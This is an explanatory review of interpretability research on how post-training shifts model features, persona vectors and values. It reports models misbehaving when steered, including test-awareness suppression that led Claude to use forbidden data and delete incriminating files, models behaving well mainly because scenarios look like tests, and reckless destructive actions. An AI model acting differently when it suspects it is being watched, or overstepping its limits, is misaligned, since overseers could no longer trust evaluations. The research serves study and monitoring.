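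Vetter and colleagues then sorted by hand the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most had labels with no apparent connection to alignment, such as conversation structure or a particular token. The rest showed a similar pattern in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

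They steered about 30 candidate features per model, and a fifth of them induced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from training. This feature is active when the model reads a request to become "evil" or "uncensored", so it both responds to a mention and changes the output. How far a feature had shifted during training did not predict how well it steered.

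Labels were a better guide. The researchers also steered 50 random features from the same lists of most shifted features in three of the models. For each feature, they took the highest misalignment rate it reached without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. The table gives the average of these rates over features.

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same lists |
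|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The comparison slightly favors the chosen features, because the researchers tried extra strengths on the promising ones. But the gap is too large for that to be its main cause.

This result seems to conflict with the deception experiments, where label search failed. One difference is that Vetter and colleagues used labels only to choose among features that had already shifted. Another is that a grader scored answers to open-ended questions, so a feature could score highly by making a model talk like a villain without making it act like one. When the team raised Gemma 3's strongest feature, the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical.

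Lowering features could also undo the misalignment. In Gemma 2, lowering a feature labeled "Megalomaniacal Declarations" brought the misalignment rate close to 1 percent in all three fields. But lowering the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. Those features were sufficient for the behavior but not necessary, perhaps because training had produced it through other features. In the earlier replication, removing ten features from one layer reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

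Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. A text can therefore strongly activate a feature without teaching a model the behavior that the feature drives.

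### Features for suspected tests

Even when experiments show that a feature affects behavior, a rise in its activation can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, compares the finished model with a version from early in *post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The finished model misbehaved less in safety tests, but it also said more often that it was being tested.

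Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on these tests. One, labeled "fake or suspicious content", activates on false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers singled out three others from the ten, labeled "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

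Some of the tests were *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. For one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, which were the same for both versions, so the rise in that set could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. A poor SAE fit is also unlikely to explain the rise, since the SAE reconstructed both versions about equally well and the features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

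The labels don't show whether the rise is desirable. A model that has become better at detecting fraud might refuse to take part in it, but one that has become better at detecting artificial scenarios might behave well only because the scenario looks like a test. Some labels don't help explain the rise. On a set of tests about financial crime, the feature that rose most had the human-written label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay".

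Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, to find out what the features did. These were the four features above, six more SAE features with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions built from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The table shows how the finished model behaved.

| Test | Remarks that it is a test, without suppression | Misaligned actions, without suppression | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression |
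|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model remark less often that it was being tested, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. When the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, the remarks decreased less and the model never took a misaligned action. The misbehavior was therefore not just a side effect of disturbing the network.

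The "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the strongest effects in longer conversations, where another model played the user and invented the situation. In one, Claude had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally did not use the data. With the feature suppressed, it did, although it could still recognize the rule and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy". In general, the model misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and showed no sign of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

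Anthropic concludes that the rise of this feature is probably partly why the model misbehaved less on such tests after training. The evidence from unsteered behavior is weaker. In 1,000 replies from the early version, the activations of the four features predicted misaligned replies only slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test.

The steering result also has several possible explanations. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, although misaligned replies to these scenarios usually include such discussion.

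Training also improved the model's behavior in some way other than making it suspicious of tests. With the same directions suppressed, the early version misbehaved more than the finished one, and sometimes more than the older Claude Sonnet 4. The finished model still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the research tasks.

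Researchers could measure how active the "fake or suspicious content" feature is when real users ask for help with something dishonest. If it is as active there as in the honeypots, its protection may carry over to ordinary use, but if it is active only when a scenario looks invented, the test results overstate how well the model will behave.

The same comparison found features that became less active after training. One activates on harmful AI characters that sound mystical, and another on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. This looks like the reverse of what happened to the toxic persona feature, and Anthropic calls the decrease suggestive of a real improvement. But neither feature was among the 14 suppressed directions, so this interpretation rests on their labels and the texts that activate them.

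On a test of sycophancy, features for factual explanation rose, which fits the finding that the model flattered users less. But the feature with the second-largest rise was labeled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses". Someone who saw only that label might have concluded the model had become more eager to please. Anthropic did not report steering either kind of feature.

### Newer Claude models

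Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The card offers two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the same protection would work outside tests. thezvi comments that finding out which is right should not be very difficult.

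In the card for the later model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internals indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. A feature for wrongdoing could therefore be active both when a model refuses to do something wrong and when it goes ahead. If such a feature became more active after training, someone would have to examine the model's behavior to tell whether refusals or wrongdoing had become more common.

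### A general change in emotional tone

Post-training also changed how active many emotion vectors were in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues report that vectors such as "brooding" became more active and those such as "playful" less active. The changes on neutral prompts and on challenging ones had a correlation of 0.90.

This suggests that training changed the model's general tone rather than teaching it a special response to difficult situations. If the model had learned to be somber only when something was wrong, the two patterns should have differed more. However, the correlation doesn't measure the size of the shifts, which could have been twice as large on challenging prompts and still have correlated at 0.90.

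The shift's effect on the model's behavior is harder to infer. An emotion's pleasantness is a poor guide, since raising either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Post-training also shifted many vectors at once, so testing the overall effect would require adding or removing the whole pattern.

In the same study, most of the strongest emotion vector activations in training transcripts came from role-play the prompt had requested or from material the model was reading. A developer who counted strong activations of "desperate" during training would mostly be counting desperation in those roles and texts. An increase might mean only that later training tasks included more fiction.

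### Code features that changed without any code

Training can change features whose labels are unrelated to the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B on school mathematics and another on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both copies, code-related features were the largest group among the late-layer features it identified as most disrupted, making up 25 percent of them after the mathematics training and 40 percent after the sentence training.

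These percentages are based on very few features: the 25 percent was 5 of 20, and the 40 percent was 4 of 10. The study found the main directions in which training had moved the activations, then shifted the original model's activations along each one by a typical amount. For each unusually disruptive direction, it listed the ten features that switched on or off most often. The study does not compare these percentages with the share of code features in the whole dictionary, so they may not be unusually high.

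A feature labeled "code" may also respond to something broader that matters for other tasks, such as symbols or a rigid layout. The study did not test whether the trained models had become worse at programming, and it did not steer the features to see what they did. It shows that the labels did not match the subject of the training, but not whether they also failed to match the models' behavior.

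The fixed list of ten features also affects the paper's conclusion that safety training works mainly on early layers. Training the model to refuse harmful requests disrupted 30 features in an early layer and 10 in a late one, while no other task disrupted more early features than late ones. But these counts are just ten times the number of directions the method flagged, three in the early layer and one in the late layer. Counting every feature that switched could give a different result.

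A small change in the model can also produce a long list of changed SAE features. After training on the sentence task, the late-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the similarity of the SAE features was only 0.56, possibly because a slight change in activations can push many features across their thresholds.

### Models that stopped refusing but still recognized harm

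The opposite mismatch is a large change in behavior with little change in what researchers read from the model. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a tool to detect whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. It reads activations from the middle layers as a model processes pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and finds the direction that separates the two groups. The separation is

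$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average position along the direction and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. A separation of 4 means that the averages are four standard deviations apart.

In one altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, the separation was 5.45, well within the range for normal models, and the direction had hardly moved, yet the model complied with 97 percent of harmful requests. Messenger concludes that readings from the middle layers cannot detect this kind of change. Across 14 models, a larger separation tended to go with less compliance (a correlation of −0.55), but the evidence is weak because Messenger tested each model on only 20 harmful requests and the rank correlation of −0.42 was not statistically significant.

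The tool's "refusal capability" measure uses a direction found by comparing requests that a model should refuse with requests that it should accept. The measure therefore reflects the type of request, and a model could score highly on it without refusing anything. Messenger did not steer along any of the tool's directions and relied on earlier research for evidence that such directions affect behavior.

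In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in coding models that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. After training on harmful examples, three models complied with more than 96 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. But probes on their late layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with scores above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

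The researchers fitted a new probe to each version of each model, so the result shows only that the information was still there after training. The harmfulness direction rotated by an average of 54 degrees across five models, and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. A feature fixed along the original direction would therefore seem to weaken, picking up about 58 percent of the signal at 54 degrees and 31 percent at 72 degrees.

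### Did the safety neurons switch off?

Tian and colleagues also tracked single neurons, the basic units of the network. In each of the five models, they selected between 1,498 and 4,524 neurons whose activity before the harmful training helped distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After the training, 43.7 to 55.2 percent of these neurons were less active. The researchers describe this as extensive suppression of safety-associated neurons that accompanied the loss of refusals.

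That description fits the numbers poorly. In four of the five models, fewer than half of the neurons became less active, whereas about half would have if training had moved each one up or down at random. A small group of neurons may still have become much less active, but the percentages cannot show this because they count every decrease equally.

The paper also tests a defense that preserves most refusals during harmful training. Of the neurons whose activity fell without the defense, between 63 and 77 percent were more active with it than without it, which the researchers interpret as a recovery. However, chance alone could produce a similar figure. If both kinds of training moved each neuron randomly and independently, by similar amounts, half of the neurons that fell in the undefended model would rise above their original level in the defended model. The other half would fall in both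 models, but about half of those would fall less in the defended one. In total, about 75 percent would appear to recover.

The two kinds of training used the same harmful data, so their effects were probably not independent, and the expected figure could be higher or lower than 75 percent. A better comparison would apply the same test to neurons unrelated to safety. Directly changing the activity of the selected neurons would show whether they affect refusals.

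Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which a harmfully trained model still had at least a 90 percent probability of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model went on to produce harmful content. A refusal feature measured only at the start of the reply could have been as active as before training, even though the model no longer maintained its refusal.

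## Do examples of a value in action predict training effects better than its description?

Examples predict the effects of training much better than descriptions do, but even the best predictions are rough. The evidence comes from researchers who start with a trait, have a model act it out, and record how the model's activations change. The usual method is to find a feature first and then name it after the texts that activate it.

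### Building a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. For "evil", researchers instruct a model to be evil in one set of runs and harmless in another, then ask it questions such as what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract one average from the other:

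$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{displays the trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{opposes the trait}}$$

To see whether training has moved a model toward the trait, researchers run the old and new versions on the same prompts and measure the change along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

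An answer about keeping the cash doesn't have to contain the word "evil", so a persona vector should be more closely tied to evil behavior than a feature labeled from web text. But the model gives that answer because someone told it to be evil, so the vector may partly represent playing a role. The vector also includes anything else that differs consistently between the two sets of answers, such as length or tone.

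Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a malicious character called Alex and had the earliest models they studied continue the story, because those models couldn't follow instructions. Vectors extracted within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining could already steer the finished chat model. This fits the finding about Claude's emotion vectors that a direction learned from depictions of a character can change how an assistant behaves.

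These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. An early vector can therefore still steer a model after the model's direction for the trait has changed a lot, even though the vector would measure the trait poorly.

The method also has trouble with traits that a model always or never displays. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two open models and raised each one. Nine traits concerned how a model carries out tasks, including being ethical and collaborative. Both models already scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine, and raising the vectors added at most 10 points. A vector for a virtue can therefore seem to do nothing in a well-behaved model. Lowering the vector would be a better test, but the researchers tried only positive strengths. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b,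 refused to write evil answers, so they had to take its "evil" vector from a fine-tuned copy.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested an "evil" vector of this kind on 468 saved versions of four open models. In 217 of them, more than 6 percent of the scored answers were misaligned. The test was whether a regression could identify these versions from how far each had shifted.

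The study also tried seven directions together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. The table also includes the study's SAE baseline.

| What the regression used | Type of regression | Misaligned versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona vector | linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| SAE features | linear | 31.8% | 19.9% |
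| Seven trait directions | linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven trait directions | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The "evil" vector missed very few misaligned versions but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven directions did far better, but only with a random forest, which can use combinations of shifts. With a linear regression, they ranked misaligned versions above safe ones about as well as the "evil" vector did (0.936 versus 0.939, where 0.5 is chance).

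The subject of the directions also mattered. Seven directions for traits such as humor and formality missed 36.9 percent of the misaligned versions, even with a random forest. The researchers derived the value directions from activations at the end of the prompt, after telling the model to embody or contradict a trait but before it replied. For this task, an instruction to have the trait was apparently enough, without answers that enacted it.

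The monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the threshold in four of 24 training runs that led to misalignment, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in four.

False alarms are likely if all fine-tuning moves a model in a similar direction. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 copies of a Qwen model, each on a different trait, and measured how the activations moved on neutral prompts. All 24 shifts pointed partly the same way, and the shared component made up about half of each shift's length. After they removed this component, the shifts for traits they expected to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. A shift along an "honesty" vector could therefore result from fine-tuning on almost anything. To check, a developer could train another copy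 on unrelated data and compare the two shifts.

### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

Liu and colleagues tried to predict the side effects of training a model before training it. For example, would a model trained to give honest feedback also moralize less, or admit uncertainty more often?

They started with 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They kept 66 that a model could display in a single exchange and whose opposite it would act out. This excluded principles about extreme dangers, because models refused to generate the opposing examples.

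They then trained four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on one value at a time. They used two methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate 5,000 synthetic conversations that display the value.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The model sees 4,000 pairs of answers and learns to favor the one that fits the value better.

Only 49 of the 66 values had enough preference data for DPO, so the main comparison uses those 49 for training and all 66 for testing.

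The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a clear yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. A confident recommendation would satisfy some values and violate others. A judge model scored how well each reply followed a value. The model's *adherence* to that value, from 0 to 1, is the average over all scenarios involving it.

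Let $a$ be the adherence to some value before training on a different one, and $a'$ the adherence afterwards. The generalization score is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose that training on honest feedback raises adherence to "no moralizing" from 0.6 to 0.8. Adherence rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so $G = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. If it had fallen from 0.6 to 0.45 instead, $G$ would be $-0.15/0.6 = -0.25$. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 also gives $G = 0.5$, although the change in behavior is a quarter as large as the rise from 0.6 to 0.8. This scaling matters little for the results, because plain differences in adherence ranked the effects almost identically in the model where the researchers checked.

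Training one value also shifted others substantially. In the smaller Qwen model after DPO, the trained value's average score was 0.33, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18.

### Descriptions against examples

Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector in five ways. Two of them use *embeddings*, vectors that a separate text model assigns to passages so that similar passages get similar vectors.

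| Representation | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | The written definition of the value |
| Behavior embedding | The text of answers that follow or oppose the value |
| Persona vector | The model's activations on such answers |
| Gradient | The direction in which DPO on such answers would push the activations |
| Weight difference | The weights of a copy trained on the answers that follow the value, minus those of a copy trained on the answers that oppose it |

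For each pair of values, the researchers computed how similar the two vectors were, then checked whether more similar pairs had higher generalization scores. The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for description embeddings.

No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, while training on A can change B more than training on B changes A. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.89. In an example of this asymmetry from Hunter and colleagues, training models to be honest and humble made them less narcissistic, but training them to be narcissistic left their honesty and humility almost unchanged.

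Part of the activation-based methods' gain over descriptions came from using examples instead of a definition. Behavior embeddings predicted training effects much better than description embeddings, although both used the same text model and no activations. The activation-based methods did better still, so activations also added something.

Definitions may fail to predict training effects because opposing values can be about the same subject. For example, one value on the list is acknowledging uncertainty, and another is answering established questions without needless hedging. Both definitions are about how firmly to state an answer, so a text model may place them close together, even though the two values can lead to quite different answers.

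A written definition also probably contains more useful information than an embedding captures. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how training on one trait would affect others, and its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05, because Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules as well as the definitions, and the traits differed from those of Liu and colleagues.

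### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves unexplained

Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.20, so vector similarity accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. If the numbers are roughly normally distributed, a predictor with a correlation of 0.45 would rank two random pairs of values correctly by generalization score about 65 percent of the time. Description embeddings would be right 52 percent of the time, and a predictor at the ceiling 86 percent.

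Most of the variation in side effects that the vectors don't explain is systematic. After DPO, the patterns of side effects in the smaller Olmo and Qwen models had a correlation of 0.89. The training method also matters, since the same Olmo model's patterns after DPO and after supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.65. More relevant examples don't seem to solve this, because building persona vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of generic answers improved the predictions only slightly.

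Hunter and colleagues compared other kinds of predictor. They studied 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on the other 23. They excluded runs in which training failed to increase the trait it targeted.

| Predictor of a side effect | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
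| Telling the model in its system prompt to display the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on examples that target no trait | 0.34 |
| The model's own forecasts | about 0.24 |

In the system prompt experiment, examples of a trait in action also predicted training effects without requiring access to the model's internals. The researchers had the model act out one trait and measured its other traits.

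The average effect did equally well, even though it doesn't depend on which trait the researchers trained. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5 9B tended to show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests, whichever trait they were trained on. On the whole, they moved toward the base model's behavior, as if fine-tuning had undone some of the earlier post-training. Similarity between two values can't capture a shift that happens whichever value is trained, so this shift may be part of what Liu and colleagues' vectors miss.

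Some side effects of training on a trait are probably the opposite of what someone would predict from the trait's name alone. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. On average, it also made them more punitive, less agreeable and less caring toward the user.

### Sets of values

Developers train models on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values. They measured each set's *coherence*, the average similarity between its values' vectors. To test whether the model would stick to its values under pressure, they inserted a reply that violated the values, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more.

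Models trained on more coherent sets returned to their values more often. The correlation was 0.43 for coherence based on persona vectors, but only 0.12 and not statistically significant for coherence based on description embeddings. Examples therefore predicted training effects better than descriptions on a second task, with a different measure of behavior.

Liu and colleagues compared vectors from before the training on values and did not measure how activations shifted afterwards. Their results support using examples to decide which values are related, but don't show that a model has become more honest when its activations move along an "honesty" vector.

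### Reading the training data in advance

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted feature shifts directly from SAE features of the training data. They used Dolci, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred ("chosen") answer and a rejected one. If a feature is active more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, DPO should make the model write text that activates that feature more.

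Single SAE features can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together. For each feature, a pair of answers counts as $+1$ if the feature is active only in the chosen answer, $-1$ if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Let $u$ be the average of these numbers over the features in a group. The researchers also sorted the pairs into clusters with similar content and computed

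$$\Delta = (\text{average } u \text{ inside the cluster}) - (\text{average } u \text{ outside it})$$

In a cluster of 100 pairs of answers to unsafe requests, a refusal feature might be active only in the chosen answer for 10 pairs and only in the rejected answer for 40. Its average difference would be $(10-40)/100 = -0.30$. If the average difference outside the cluster is 0.05, then $\Delta = -0.35$, and training on this data should make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen answers may be longer, which would activate more features of every kind.

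The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared feature activity in its replies before and after. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which looks for effects specific to certain types of prompt, accounted for 58 percent. Some of those types made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model much.

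These figures are much higher than those for the value vectors, but the task was easier. Bhalla and colleagues measured features on replies to prompts from the training dataset, while Liu and colleagues predicted how a model's conduct would be judged on values they had not trained. DPO also directly teaches a model to write more like the chosen answers, so a feature that merely responds to the word "honestly" could rise as predicted if those answers used the word more often.

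### Did the predicted shifts match behavior?

In the cases that the researchers followed up, judged behavior changed in the predicted direction. The analysis suggested that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer of them. It also suggested four narrower changes, all of which occurred:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
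- recognizing which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects

These were among the most striking patterns in the data, so they can't be used to estimate how often a typical prediction would match behavior. A prediction could also hold for one subject but mislead in general. On broad tests of sycophancy, the model already scored high before DPO and changed little, so a developer who expected flattery to increase everywhere would have been wrong.

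The researchers then tried to prevent the unwanted changes. Removing training examples that matched patterns for questionable fan fiction did not fully stop DPO from encouraging it, perhaps because related examples also taught it. Even the best intervention produced a statistically significant reduction in only one of the four narrower behaviors, the invented links. Features that correctly predict a change may therefore identify only some of the data responsible for it.

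Refusal was easier to control. Adjusting the training reward with an internal measure of refusal increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Raising a refusal vector on the chosen answers during training worked less well. Afterward, steering with the same vector affected refusals less than before. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by a smaller amount. The same activation along the refusal direction therefore no longer implied the same tendency to refuse.
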